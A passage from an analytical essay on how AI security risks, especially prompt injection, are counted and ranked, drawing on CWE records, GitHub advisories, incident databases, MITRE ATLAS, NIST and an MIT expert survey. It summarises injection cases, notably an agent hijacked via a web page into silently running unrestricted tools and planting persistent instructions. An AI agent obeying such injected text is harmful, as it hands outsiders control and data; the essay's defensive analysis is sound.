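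Injection is fifth on OWASP's web list, down from third in 2021. That category combines cross-site scripting, which is frequent and usually does little damage, with SQL injection, which is rarer and does more. All three of these rankings are based on records, yet SQL injection is second in one, part of the fifth-place category in another, and outside the top ten in the third.

Prompt injection appears in none of them under its own name. The CWE catalogue added an entry for it in November 2024, after Max Rattray of the security company Praetorian proposed one. MITRE's *CWE-1427* defines the weakness as building prompts in which the model cannot tell user input from the developer's directives, and places it under command injection. By mid-October 2026, only 19 vulnerabilities had been mapped to the entry, according to GCVE's *CWE-1427*. The fifteen weaknesses that narrowly missed the 2025 Top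 25 had 3,199 mappings, or about 213 each (MITRE, 2025).

Those 19 records are weak evidence against ranking prompt injection first, because the label is applied inconsistently. Microsoft published EchoLeak seven months after the CWE-1427 entry appeared, but filed it under general injection. MITRE's mapping notes may support that choice, since they advise that a different weakness might fit if the prompt came from an untrusted third party, as in indirect injection. Others have used CWE-1427 for indirect injection. A record from October 2026 describes how attackers could plant instructions in web pages that MoviePilot, an open-source program, reads with an LLM, and get it to run commands on the host computer.

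A November 2026 entry in vuln.today's *CWE-1427* describes a flaw in Johnson Controls building-control software that makes the program load an attacker's file instead of the right one. The description mentions no language model. The label is probably a typing error for CWE-427, the weakness for insecure search paths. The site lists only 17 vulnerabilities under CWE-1427, so this entry makes up about 6% of them.

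### Who writes the AI records

The AI Incident Database depends on public reports, mostly news stories, which anyone can submit. Volunteer editors decide whether each report describes a new incident, write a short summary, and name the developer, the deployer and whoever was harmed. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) instructs editors to accept an event only if it harmed someone or nearly did, and if the harm probably wouldn't have happened in much the same way without the AI. Editors record public allegations without ruling on whether they are true.

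The guide classifies a vulnerability that hasn't yet harmed anyone as an "issue", which is a separate kind of record. EchoLeak would presumably be an issue. A near miss counts as an incident only if something outside the system prevented the harm. Editors usually leave out events in which a built-in safeguard worked as designed, so an injection attempt stopped by an application's own filter would normally not appear in the database.

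The OECD automates the first step with a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event, according to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. Both sources favour incidents that journalists find interesting. A company that discovers its assistant has leaked a contract has good reason to keep quiet, so that incident is less likely to be recorded than a deepfake of a politician. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, describes AI incident databases in general as reliant on citizens' reports, volunteer labour and uncertain donations.

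Vulnerability databases instead rely on authorised organisations to assign CVE numbers and publish the records, including the description and usually the CWE label. GitLab and Amazon do this for their own products, and companies such as VulnCheck do it for other people's. Analysts at the US National Vulnerability Database and at CISA may add labels and scores later. Publishing habits matter because some organisations publish far more records than others. GCVE's page credits VulnCheck with 6,106 records in 180 days, compared with 312 for GitLab and 135 for Amazon. Records can also appear months after a flaw becomes public. A prompt injection flaw in Context7, which supplies documentation to AI coding agents, became public on 5 March 2026 and got its CVE record on 18 August.

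These databases cover flaws whether or not anyone was hurt, which makes them better than news reports at catching security problems early. They miss harm that involves no flaw in a particular product version, such as harm to a patient who follows a chatbot's bad advice. They also miss flaws that a company quietly fixes in its own service.

GitHub, the code-hosting platform, publishes advisories about open-source packages. A package's maintainers usually write the advisory, and GitHub checks it and adds the affected versions, a severity rating and CWE labels. Since developers build many LLM applications from open-source packages, these advisories are a good place to look for AI flaws.

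### What 295 GitHub advisories contained

For *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) searched GitHub's advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 for words such as "llm", "openai", "langchain" and "mcp". They found 295 advisories affecting 133 packages. One author read each package's documentation to see what it did, and a second checked the result. They judged that 84 packages existed mainly to run or coordinate LLMs, 16 were general tools often used with LLMs, and 33, with 35 advisories, had little to do with LLMs.

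They then drew 100 advisories at random from the 260 that affected the first two groups. Two of them independently assigned each advisory to every applicable category in OWASP's 2025 LLM list. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement. They resolved disagreements by discussion.

| OWASP category (2025) | Advisories out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Supply chain | 44 |
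| Excessive agency | 20 |
| Prompt injection | 18 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 17 |
| Unbounded consumption | 17 |
| Improper output handling | 12 |
| Data and model poisoning | 7 |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | 1 |
| System prompt leakage | 0 |
| Misinformation | 0 |

The numbers add up to more than 100 because 37 advisories had several labels. Prompt injection often appeared with other labels. Ten advisories combined it with improper output handling, ten combined it with excessive agency, and seven had all three. In one typical case, an attacker's text influenced the output that the model passed to a tool, and the tool ran that output unchecked as a command.

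Shifat and colleagues found no evidence of a new class of code flaw specific to LLMs. The most common underlying flaws in the 295 advisories were code injection (24), general command injection (22) and unsafe deserialisation (22), in which a program rebuilds stored data into working objects and can end up running an attacker's code. Developers can catch many of these bugs with tools they already have.

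The finding is weaker evidence about prompt injection than it may seem, because it rests on the CWE labels people had put on the advisories, and people tend to choose labels they know. In the same study, two readers found prompt injection in 18 of 100 advisories, which suggests about 47 in the 260 from which the sample was drawn. Months later, the entire CVE system had 19 records under CWE-1427, the label for prompt injection, so counting by label alone would have missed most of the cases.

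The supply chain figure also needs care because GitHub's advisories cover packages that other developers build on, and a flaw in such a package is almost by definition a supply chain risk. A sample of attacks on finished products would probably put that category much lower. The order of the next four categories, at 20, 18, 17 and 17, could easily change with another random sample of 100.

Prompt injection came third in this count, but it would have ranked outside the top ten based on OWASP's own 2026 incident data. People can recompute a ranking from records only once everyone has agreed which records to use.

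### Misuse and unreliable output

News-based records show a different pattern. Huwyler (2025), in *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance*, sorted 133 incidents from the AI Incident Database into nine categories of his own. Misuse accounted for 81 of them (61%), unreliable output such as invented facts for 36 (27%), and supply chain problems for seven (5%). He concludes that academic research prioritises novel attacks, such as inputs subtly altered to cause model errors, while failures in practice are mostly misuse and unreliable output.

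The conclusion is plausible, and if it's right, it seriously undermines any list that experts write from what they find interesting. But the study supports only half of it. Huwyler reviewed 47 earlier sources to build his taxonomy but doesn't report how many covered each threat, so he gives no count to support the claim about academic priorities.

The incident data also has problems. Huwyler describes the sample in the results section as incidents reported between 30 May and 17 November 2025, but in the methods section he describes incidents from 2019 to 2025 and names unreliable output and bias as the most common failures. He doesn't report a second coder or any measure of agreement between coders. His misuse category combines prompt injection and jailbreaking with deepfakes and disinformation, so readers can't tell how many of the 81 cases were prompt injections. He thinks the low counts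 for bias and for drift (models that get worse as the world changes) are probably due to companies not disclosing internal failures.

Automated sorting of the same database with the MIT taxonomy gives different proportions: 29% for malicious actors and misuse, 26% for safety, failures and limitations, and 22% for discrimination and toxicity, according to AI Incident Database's *MIT*. Part of the difference must come from the periods covered, since cheap image and voice generators have made fraud much easier, but some comes from how each taxonomy defines its categories.

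### Four problems with counting, and the replies

Shifat and colleagues' keywords brought in 35 advisories for packages that had little to do with LLMs, and must have missed relevant ones that didn't mention a model. Defenders of counting can reply that this kind of error is easy to fix, unlike an error in a voter's memory. The researchers published their annotated data and guidelines, so a sceptic can add keywords, run the search again and see whether the order changes.

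A harder problem is that the records have no field for whether an LLM was involved. An advisory for spacy-llm, a package that connects LLMs to a text-processing library, correctly carries the code injection label, but only its text shows that an attacker would get in through a prompt template. A new field would fix this for future records but would do little for old ones. MITRE is moving in that direction. It gathered its AI-related weaknesses into a single view in April 2026, and in October it introduced a way to mark two weaknesses as overlapping, according to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026). Publishers still have to choose the right label, and judging by the Johnson Controls record, they won't always do so.

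Counts can also include one event several times. By 2024 the AI Incident Database had more than 3,000 reports about roughly 750 incidents, so counting reports would have measured press attention. The editors count incidents instead and attach later articles to the existing record. Yet the current guide allows a whole campaign and the separate incidents within it to have their own records when both are useful, which helps readers but can count the same events twice. One attack can also fall into several categories, as in 37 of the 100 advisories. An analyst then has to choose between dividing a single count among the advisory's labels and counting only the label that describes how the attack began. Both rules are defensible, but prompt injection would do better under the second.

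The most serious problem is unreported harm, which no amount of data cleaning can recover. These gaps aren't random, so they can distort the order of the categories. A scanner can easily find a missing login check, but the theft of a document through an assistant's ordinary web request may look like normal traffic, and the victim may never learn of it. Unreported harm probably explains at least part of the two zeros in Shifat and colleagues' table, and they caution that the zeros may reflect what gets reported. A model that confidently misinforms people, for example, rarely leads to an advisory about a package.

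One reply is to make reporting compulsory. The AI Incident Database's *Initial Collection Methodology* contrasts AI with aviation, where US law requires the industry to report incidents. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) points to the EU's AI Act, which includes a duty to report "serious" incidents to national authorities. The duty should improve the record of the worst events, but a leaked mailbox may not count as serious, and a company can't report a theft it hasn't noticed.

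Another reply is that testers could run the same injection attempts against thousands of LLM applications and publish the share of applications that fail, much as the web list's contributors test for flaws. That would supply the missing denominator without relying on victims to come forward. It would measure how many applications are open to attack, but not how often attackers try or what they take, which would need a separate estimate.

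## The case for grading evidence without ranking: MITRE ATLAS and the NIST taxonomy

The same attack can do little harm in one system and severe harm in another, but a ranking based on votes or incident counts gives every reader the same order. If someone injects instructions into a translation app, the worst result may be a rude translation. If the target is an agent that holds a company's passwords and can run commands on its servers, the attacker may gain control of those servers. The developers of these two systems should rank prompt injection differently, and better incident data won't produce one ranking that suits both.

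In its taxonomy, NIST makes no recommendation on how much risk to accept, because that is "highly contextual and specific to applications and use cases". It also "deliberately leaves aside" how organisations should decide what to build or use in light of the attacks it describes.

The argument is that a public catalogue can establish once, for everybody, whether an attack works and whether a criminal has ever used it, but not how much damage it would do to a particular system. That depends on what the system can read, what it can do and who can send it text. The people who run the system know those things and the catalogue's editors don't, so an editor who ranks the risks has to guess at facts that readers already know.

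Attackers also combine techniques, which makes any single one hard to rank. A prompt injection achieves little against a model with no tools and no private data, but the same text can be the first step in taking over a computer if the model has a memory and a tool that runs commands. Anyone who ranks injection on its own has to make assumptions about the steps that follow.

### How MITRE builds ATLAS

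MITRE modelled ATLAS on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of how intruders behave in ordinary computer networks. The tactics in ATLAS include getting in, running code, staying in and getting data out. Each tactic contains techniques, some of which have sub-techniques. ATLAS also lists mitigations, and its case studies each describe one attack as a series of techniques.

Prompt injection is technique AML.T0051, under the execution tactic. MITRE's *LLM Prompt Injection* lists three sub-techniques: direct, indirect and triggered. Direct and indirect injection have their usual meanings. In triggered injection, a user's action or an event in the system sets off the malicious prompt. As a hypothetical example, text in a shared document might have no effect until the user asks the assistant to open a calendar.

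In one case study, researchers at the security company HiddenLayer hid instructions in a web page for OpenClaw to read. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that carries out tasks across a user's systems without continuous supervision. The instructions imitated the markers that OpenClaw uses to control its model, and the model silently ran a tool with no restrictions on what the tool could execute. The resulting script planted instructions in the agent's future system prompts, so the attacker could keep sending it commands from a remote server, according to MITRE (2026). A rank for prompt injection alone wouldn't show that a defender could stop this attack at several points, for instance by restricting the agent's tools while it handles untrusted text or by protecting its memory.

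ATLAS has grown quickly. It launched in June 2021 with 30 techniques, 17 sub-techniques and 13 case studies (MITRE, 2021). By September 2025 it had 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies (MITRE, *Updates*, 2025). *MITRE ATLAS explained*, from the security vendor Vectra AI, lists 84 techniques for a later release, and case study numbers had reached AML.CS0051 by February 2026.

Much of the recent growth in ATLAS came from Secure AI, a project that MITRE runs with private companies. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) credits the project with more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques, more than 20 case studies and more than ten mitigations. MITRE also moved ATLAS to monthly releases, whereas it updates ATT&CK about every six months.

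### Who contributes, and what evidence an entry needs

Anyone can propose a technique, a mitigation or a case study to ATLAS. The ATLAS website checks each uploaded case study against a fixed format, according to a copy of the project's documentation at ecosyste.ms. This check catches missing fields but not false claims, so MITRE's ATLAS team does the substantive review.

Some companies have a closer role than outside contributors. Sixteen took part in Secure AI, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike, Fortinet, JPMorganChase and Lloyds. Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, helped MITRE develop the agent techniques added to ATLAS in September 2025. This raises a milder version of the worry about OWASP's sponsors, because a vendor can help get a technique into ATLAS but can't get it ranked above others. It probably also helps that the banks in the group mostly buy security products rather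 than sell them.

MITRE requires less evidence for ATLAS than for ATT&CK. It adds a technique to ATT&CK only if real adversaries have used it, and it turns away "lab-only proofs of concept" and methods seen only in red-team exercises, according to MITRE's *Contribute*. EchoLeak would fail that test, because nobody but researchers is known to have used it. For ATLAS, MITRE accepts laboratory work and red-team demonstrations too. Since September 2025 it has labelled techniques with one of three maturity grades, which MITRE defines by the evidence behind a technique's use:

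- **Feasible:** researchers have shown that the technique works in a research or academic setting.
- **Demonstrated:** a red team or a demonstration has shown that it works on a realistic AI-enabled system.
- **Realized:** an attacker has used it in a real incident.

Grading avoids the delay of ranking by incidents, because MITRE can add an attack soon after researchers publish it and label it as unproven outside the laboratory. Unreported attacks also distort grades less than counts, because MITRE needs only one well-documented attack to grade a technique as "realized".

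But the grades are crude because one attack is enough. A technique that a criminal tried once gets the same grade as one that criminals use every day. The definitions don't cover how often an attack succeeds, how much skill it takes or how much harm it does. A grade presumably can't fall either, since a real attack stays on record after everyone has fixed the flaw.

### How mature is prompt injection?

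Prompt injection (AML.T0051) has the highest grade, "realized", on two sites that republish ATLAS data, insidejob (in *LLM Prompt Injection*) and PromptRiskDB. PromptRiskDB also lists direct injection as realized.

MITRE seems less sure in its OpenClaw report, where it appears to grade direct, indirect and triggered injection together as "demonstrated". It may have graded only what people had done to OpenClaw, which would fit the four cases it investigated, all of them the work of researchers. But it also writes that the techniques in the report had been demonstrated or realized "elsewhere in the wild", which suggests that the grades rest on wider evidence. Readers could therefore reach different conclusions about whether criminals have used prompt injection.

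The breadth of the category matters here, as it did in OWASP's vote. If an attacker has used prompt injection in any form, the whole technique counts as realized. The grade is therefore compatible with no criminal ever having carried out an attack like EchoLeak. Separate grades for the sub-techniques help with this, provided that people look at them and that the case studies are in the right place. (PromptRiskDB's page on direct injection includes the HiddenLayer exercise, in which the injection came from a web page.)

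### How NIST writes and revises its taxonomy

NIST first released a draft taxonomy of these attacks, NISTIR 8269, through its cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE. It opened a draft of the current taxonomy, AI 100-2, for public comment on 8 March 2023. Mitchell (2023) reported in *NIST closes comment period on draft report addressing ‘adversarial machine learning’* that comments closed on 30 September. NIST published the first edition in January 2024.

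The second edition had six authors, from NIST, Northeastern University, Cisco and the UK AI Security Institute. They drew partly on their own research and thanked outsiders for comments on a draft. Cisco sells AI security and later published a rival framework, so NIST's process also involves commercial interests. The taxonomy is voluntary guidance.

In March 2025 NIST said it planned to update the taxonomy every year, but the next public draft came out more than nineteen months later, on 9 November 2026. It has a new number, SP 2400-102, and lists one author, Maia Hamin, who also worked on the second edition. The abstract describes the same way of classifying attacks. It also uses "SI systems" three times where the 2025 abstract had "AI systems", without explaining the abbreviation, which is awkward in a document meant to standardise terminology.

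Between the two editions, NIST posted a corrected file and then found an error on a page of the index, which it left for a future revision. Slow revision does little harm to a vocabulary and may even help, since people can't standardise on terms that change every month. It is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to know what attackers are doing now. The 2025 edition's section on agents was two paragraphs long and described research on agent security as still in its early stages. Less than three months later, Microsoft and Aim Labs disclosed EchoLeak.

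### Sorting attacks by goal, capability and stage

NIST classifies an attack by the type of AI system, the stage at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For generative AI it recognises four goals. An attacker may want to stop other people using the system (availability), make it perform wrongly (integrity), obtain restricted information (privacy) or get round limits the owner set (misuse).

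The NIST taxonomy also lists four attacker capabilities: changing the training data, changing the model itself, sending the model queries, and altering documents and web pages that the model will read. NIST calls the last of these resource control. The job applicant who hides a line in their CV has this capability.

| | Direct prompt injection (NISTAML.018) | Indirect prompt injection (NISTAML.015) |
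|---|---|---|
| Who attacks | The system's main user | A third party |
| Capability needed | Query access | Resource control |
| Stage | Deployment | Deployment |
| Possible goals | Availability, integrity, privacy, misuse | Availability, integrity, privacy |

NIST uses the label NISTAML.018 more broadly than its name in the index suggests, applying it also to jailbreaks and to direct prompting attacks in general.

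Kiribuchi and colleagues complained about duplication because NIST has to list the same attack under several goals, as the bottom row shows. The row on capabilities is more useful to a team deciding what to work on. If a company's model receives only what its own staff type, outsiders control none of its input, and the team can reasonably put indirect injection near the bottom of its list, wherever OWASP puts it. If the team later connects the model to a mailbox, anyone who can send it an email can control some of that input, and indirect injection should move up.

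NIST's taxonomy is less helpful for judging how strong the evidence is. NIST describes its contents as the "most widely studied and effective attacks", and what academics study may differ from what attackers do. Under indirect injection, NIST describes many attacks that researchers have demonstrated or only theorised about. One is an email that makes an assistant send similar emails to everyone in the user's contacts. Others make a model waste time on a pointless task, stop using its search tool or garble its output. NIST files those three under availability and cites one reference for all of them. A careful reader can work out the state of the evidence from the citations, but a maturity grade would make it much easier to see.

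### Setting priorities without a ranking

Critics of ATLAS usually complain that it leaves readers to work out what to do first. *MITRE ATLAS*, a review by the consultancy Rubinlake, warns that ATLAS by itself isn't a complete set of controls, a testing method or a compliance programme. ATLAS lists dozens of techniques in no order of importance. To choose among them, a developer has to understand both the system and the people who might attack it, and a small company often understands only the system.

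OpenClaw's *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)* takes the alternative approach of applying the catalogue to the project's own parts, including the agent, the gateway that checks who is connecting, the links to services such as WhatsApp and Slack, and the marketplace for add-ons. The people who maintain those parts know which ones accept text from strangers, which a generic list can't include.

MITRE also gives such teams a way to gather their own evidence. Secure AI wrote playbooks for imitating attacks, and Cunningham and Dotter report that the initial scenarios included prompt injection against organisations' chatbots. A team that runs one of these scenarios learns whether the attack works on its own system, which is more useful to the team than an industry-wide rank.

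Defenders of ATLAS can also argue that a false ranking does harm, because a team may test for the ten listed risks and miss an eleventh that its own design makes dangerous. Thoughtworks' *MITRE ATLAS* (2026) reports a similar problem among teams that lack a shared vocabulary, which often overlook security risks or reduce them to "a checkbox exercise". This is one consultancy's experience, and it supports having a common catalogue more than it supports leaving the catalogue unranked.

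The case against a universal ranking is strong for a company with its own security team, but it is too much to expect everyone else to rank risks themselves. Systems also differ less than the argument implies, since most LLM applications are exposed to prompt injection in some form. A default order for a typical application would be a reasonable place to start, especially if its editors described that application. And the people who know a system best usually built it, so they have their own reasons to think it is safe. OWASP's voters have biases too, but they aren't judging the safety of their own systems.

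### When a grade becomes a ranking

MITRE has added a filter to the ATLAS site that sorts techniques by maturity. Cunningham and Dotter say it lets users "better prioritize emerging versus mature threats", but that wording leaves open which kind should come first. A hospital with a small security budget might start with realized techniques, while a company that builds agents might prefer feasible ones, since attackers may try those next.

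MITRE went further in its OpenClaw investigation. It described maturity "as a proxy for real-world likelihood" and proposed using the techniques that came up most often, prompt injection among them, to decide which vulnerabilities to address first. MITRE also identified seven techniques as new and unique to OpenClaw. The investigation was the first of a planned series on agents and an early test of a faster kind of report, meant to give defenders guidance soon after an attack becomes known. MITRE dated the report 9 February 2026, six days after the last of its four cases.

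In the announcement, *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, Sundar (2026) went further and wrote that the team had worked out which "chokepoint techniques" adversaries rely on. That claim effectively ranks the techniques, and the evidence for it is thin. All four cases were the work of researchers and came from a ten-day period. Researchers tend to choose attacks that are new or make a good demonstration, so prompt injection may be common in their work but not among criminals.

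Others have assigned numbers to ATLAS entries. PromptRiskDB shows a "priority score" of 118 for prompt injection and 141 for direct injection, so direct injection has a higher priority than the category that contains it. Both have the maturity grade "realized", so something else must explain the difference.

A maturity grade tends to become a coarse ranking in practice. It can't place prompt injection above a compromised software supply chain, for example, because attackers have used both. The greater danger is that teams will treat the grade as a measure of likelihood and start with "realized" attacks. They would then reach the newest attacks last, which is the delay that MITRE avoided by accepting laboratory evidence. A single past attack is also a poor guide to how likely the next one is, because that requires an estimate of how often attackers will try and how often they will succeed.

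## The case for ranking by estimated probability and severity

Outside AI, risk managers usually rank risks by expected harm, the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. According to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), ISO 31000, an international risk management standard, recommends that organisations set priorities this way and spend on prevention in proportion.

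Ranking risks by expected harm can give a very different order from ranking them by the number of past events. Suppose that petty frauds through a company's chatbot cost $10,000 each and happen 100 times a year, while the theft of its customer database would cost $100 million and happens once every 20 years on average. The frauds cost $1 million a year and the theft averages $5 million a year, so the theft deserves more attention. Yet a typical five-year record would contain about 500 frauds and no thefts.

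Nobody knows the probability or severity of prompt injection, but supporters of estimation can argue that every ranking depends on assumptions about both. Someone who votes for prompt injection over supply chain risks presumably thinks it is more common, more damaging or harder to prevent, but the ballot doesn't record which, whereas an estimate does. If an expert puts the chance of a $100 million loss at 10%, a colleague can ask where the 10% came from and dispute it separately from the size of the loss.

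Estimates can also cover harms that haven't happened yet, which matters for a technology whose uses change every few months. Judging by the earlier surveys it reviews, the study by Saeri and colleagues is the largest attempt so far to rank AI risks this way. It started from a list of risks that some of the same researchers had already compiled.

### How the MIT AI Risk Repository collects risks

In *The AI Risk Repository* (2024), Slattery, Saeri and colleagues set out to combine existing classifications of AI risk, which often used the same word for different things. They searched several academic databases and applied inclusion rules they had fixed in advance. They then asked the people who had written these documents what was missing, and followed citations backwards and forwards. This gave them 43 documents.

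The repository's compilers copied the risks from each document into a database, with quotations and page numbers, so readers can check any entry against the original. They recorded the risks as each source presented them, without interpreting them, so two documents that describe the same attack in different words can produce two entries.

The team started sorting the entries with the existing classification that fitted best, and changed the categories whenever a risk didn't fit. They ended up with two taxonomies because some sources described causes, such as people building a dangerous AI by mistake, and others described hazards, such as poor training data. The causal taxonomy classifies each entry by the answers to three questions.

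| Question | Share of entries, 2025 version of the paper |
|---|---|
| Who or what causes the risk? | AI 41%, people 39%, other or unclear 20% |
| Does someone intend the outcome? | Unintentional 35%, intentional 34%, unclear 31% |
| When does it happen? | After deployment 62%, before deployment 13%, unclear 25% |

A person typically causes a prompt injection intentionally, after deployment. If a legitimate user triggers one by accident, it is classified as unintentional.

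The domain taxonomy sorts the same entries by subject into seven domains and 24 subdomains. The domains are discrimination and toxicity, privacy and security, misinformation, malicious actors and misuse, human-computer interaction, socioeconomic and environmental harm, and failures of AI systems themselves. Others have used this taxonomy to sort incidents and laws.

Prompt injection belongs in subdomain 2.2, "AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks". The definition covers flaws in AI systems, development tools and hardware that let someone gain unauthorised access, breach data or manipulate a system into unsafe behaviour. Poisoned training data and compromised chips also fit this definition, so any figure for 2.2 covers a much larger group of risks than prompt injection alone.

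The MIT AI Risk Repository team adds frameworks in batches and takes suggestions through a public feedback form. The repository's *Repository Update* (2025) lists 13 frameworks added in December 2024, nine in April 2025 and nine in December 2025, which brought the total to 74. Saeri and colleagues put the number of risks at 1,725, though some of the project's pages still give the older totals of 65 frameworks and 1,600 risks. The December 2025 batch included two studies that built their categories from real events, one of them a MITRE report on 135 chatbot incidents, so the repository now draws partly on incident records as well as experts' lists.

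### What a count of mentions can show

When the repository had 1,612 risks from 65 documents, subdomain 2.2 (AI security) held 7% of the entries, and 37% of the documents mentioned it. Only exposure to toxic content (8%) and lack of capability or robustness (9%) had a larger share of entries. These shares measure how often the documents list a risk, so they don't show that AI security ranks near the top in probability or severity.

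The count shows what people who write frameworks have paid attention to, and it exposes gaps such as AI welfare, which has under 1% of the entries. But the count can't measure how likely or how bad a risk is, because a framework can include a trivial risk as easily as a terrible one.

The count also depends on how finely the sources divide their subjects. Security attacks have about five entries for each document that mentions them, while unfair discrimination has about two and a half. Discrimination appears in far more of the documents (63%) than security attacks do, but has a slightly smaller share of the entries (6%). Security writers seem to split their field into many named attacks, each of which adds to the total. Frameworks also borrow from one another, so two dozen documents that mention a risk represent fewer than two dozen independent opinions.

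### How the Delphi study worked

Saeri and colleagues recruited 272 experts in 37 countries to rate the 24 subdomains in a Delphi study with three rounds, held in September, October and November 2025. After each round, the experts saw charts of the panel's answers and one another's anonymous reasons, and could then revise their own ratings. This method is meant to let experts learn from good arguments without deferring to the most famous panel members. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

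For each risk they knew about, experts estimated how much harm it would cause between 2025 and 2030. They did this by dividing 100 points among five levels of severity, so someone who was unsure could spread the points out. The full scale covers ten kinds of harm. These are the three most relevant to prompt injection, as given by MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the project:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Privacy |
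|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | At most a contained breach of basic data |
| 2 Minor | Serious injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Identifiable data on up to 1,000 people |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Identifiable data on up to 1 million people |
| 4 Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Over 1 million people, up to a collapse of privacy across a society |
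| 5 Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | A total surveillance state or global loss of privacy |

If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, experts used whichever level was highest.

The experts did the exercise twice. In the "business as usual" scenario, organisations and governments continue their current practices and add no safeguards specific to AI. In the "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The researchers kept that description short because they feared that a specific budget would anchor people on a number few could interpret. As a result, two experts may have imagined quite different policies.

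### From points to a score

The expected severity of a risk is the average of the five levels, weighted by the probability of each:

Expected severity = (1 × negligible) + (2 × minor) + (3 × substantial) + (4 × severe) + (5 × catastrophic)

MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* gives an example with probabilities of 20%, 30%, 30%, 15% and 5% for severity levels 1 to 5. Multiplying each probability by its level gives 0.2, 0.6, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.25, which add up to 2.55. The chance of at least substantial harm is 30% + 15% + 5%, or 50%.

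This formula is simple to compute and its results are easy to compare, but it doesn't give expected harm in the sense that the argument for this method requires. It treats the step from minor to substantial harm as equal to the step from severe to catastrophic. In money, the first step is from thousands of dollars to millions, and the second is from hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions.

A hypothetical second risk shows how much this matters. It has a 45% chance of minor harm, a 55% chance of substantial harm and no chance of anything worse. The table uses the lowest value in each harm level's range.

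| Level | Lowest loss at that level | MIT FutureTech's example | Invented risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | $0 | 20% | 0% |
| Minor | $10,000 | 30% | 45% |
| Substantial | $1 million | 30% | 55% |
| Severe | $100 million | 15% | 0% |
| Catastrophic | $100 billion | 5% | 0% |
| Expected severity | | 2.55 | 2.55 |
| Expected loss | | About $5 billion | About $550,000 |

The two risks have the same score, although one's expected loss is about nine thousand times the other's. Nearly all of the $5 billion comes from the 5% chance of catastrophe. Anyone ranking risks by expected harm should therefore look mainly at the catastrophic column, which is also the one experts are least able to estimate.

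### The five highest scores

The table gives the panel's top five under business as usual. The last column is from Slattery and colleagues' earlier count of repository entries.

| Risk | Expected severity | Chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 (95% confidence interval) | Share of repository entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 4% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 1% |
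| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 5% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 4% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | 3% |

Competitive dynamics, meaning races between companies or countries that lead them to release unsafe systems, shares the top score but accounts for only 1% of the repository's entries, which is good evidence against ranking by number of mentions. The order within the five means little, since only 0.05 points separate the highest from the lowest and the confidence intervals overlap. Sorting by the chance of catastrophe would also move competitive dynamics from joint first to fourth.

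Under business as usual, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. Pragmatic mitigations lowered every risk's expected severity, by between 0.36 and 0.53 points. With these mitigations, the estimated chance of catastrophe stayed above 5% for all 24 risks and above 10% for five: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralisation.

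The study also showed all the experts all 24 risks and asked them to pick up to three that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%) came first, followed by power centralisation (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), and then loss of consensus reality and dangerous capabilities (21.6% each). Only three of these are in the top five by expected severity. Overreliance on AI came eighth in the vote and twentieth by expected severity.

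Voting and estimating produce different rankings even with the same panel. Saeri and colleagues suggest that voters may have picked risks that are prominent outside their own field, or may have cared about things the severity scale leaves out. The first explanation would support estimating over voting, while the second would suggest that the estimates missed something.

### Where AI security came

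AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks ranked outside the top five, with an expected severity of at most 3.44. With pragmatic mitigations, the panel estimated their chance of causing a catastrophe at between 5% and 10%. They were also outside the top five in the vote on leading concerns, so at most about a fifth of the experts picked them.

"Weapons and cyberattacks" is near the top of the results, but that category covers people who use AI to attack something else, for instance by having a model write malware. Planting instructions in an email to take control of an assistant is an attack on the AI system itself, which belongs in 2.2. The two can overlap when an attacker hijacks an agent and uses it to break into other computers.

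The experts' written reasons help explain the middling result. One expected attackers to find new openings faster than defenders could close them, and predicted frequent substantial incidents, some severe ones and a low but plausible chance of catastrophe. Another, who listed AI security as a top concern, agreed with David C that protection has to come from outside the model, but added that such protection is fallible.

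If the first of those experts is right, AI security flaws mostly cause frequent, medium-sized harm. A ranking based on civilisation-scale damage will put such a risk below one that rarely causes harm but could kill millions. OWASP's voters were instead judging which risks someone building an LLM application should deal with. That developer can limit what an injected email can do, but can't do much about power centralisation. Prompt injection can therefore be the first thing a developer should work on without being among the worst things AI could do to the world by 2030.

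The study's sector ratings come closer to what a company needs than its overall ranking does. Experts rated finance and insurance as highly vulnerable to AI security flaws. They also rated companies that supply computing power and data as highly vulnerable to these flaws, though they thought those companies fairly safe from most AI risks. A bank could reasonably rank AI security higher than the overall ranking does.

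The panel disagreed about who is vulnerable. The median expert considered AI users highly vulnerable to these attacks. One expert objected that attacks reach developers and the companies that deploy AI, and that users only suffer the consequences. In EchoLeak, the employee did nothing wrong and the company lost control of its data, so both descriptions fit to some extent.

### Who was on the panel, and who paid

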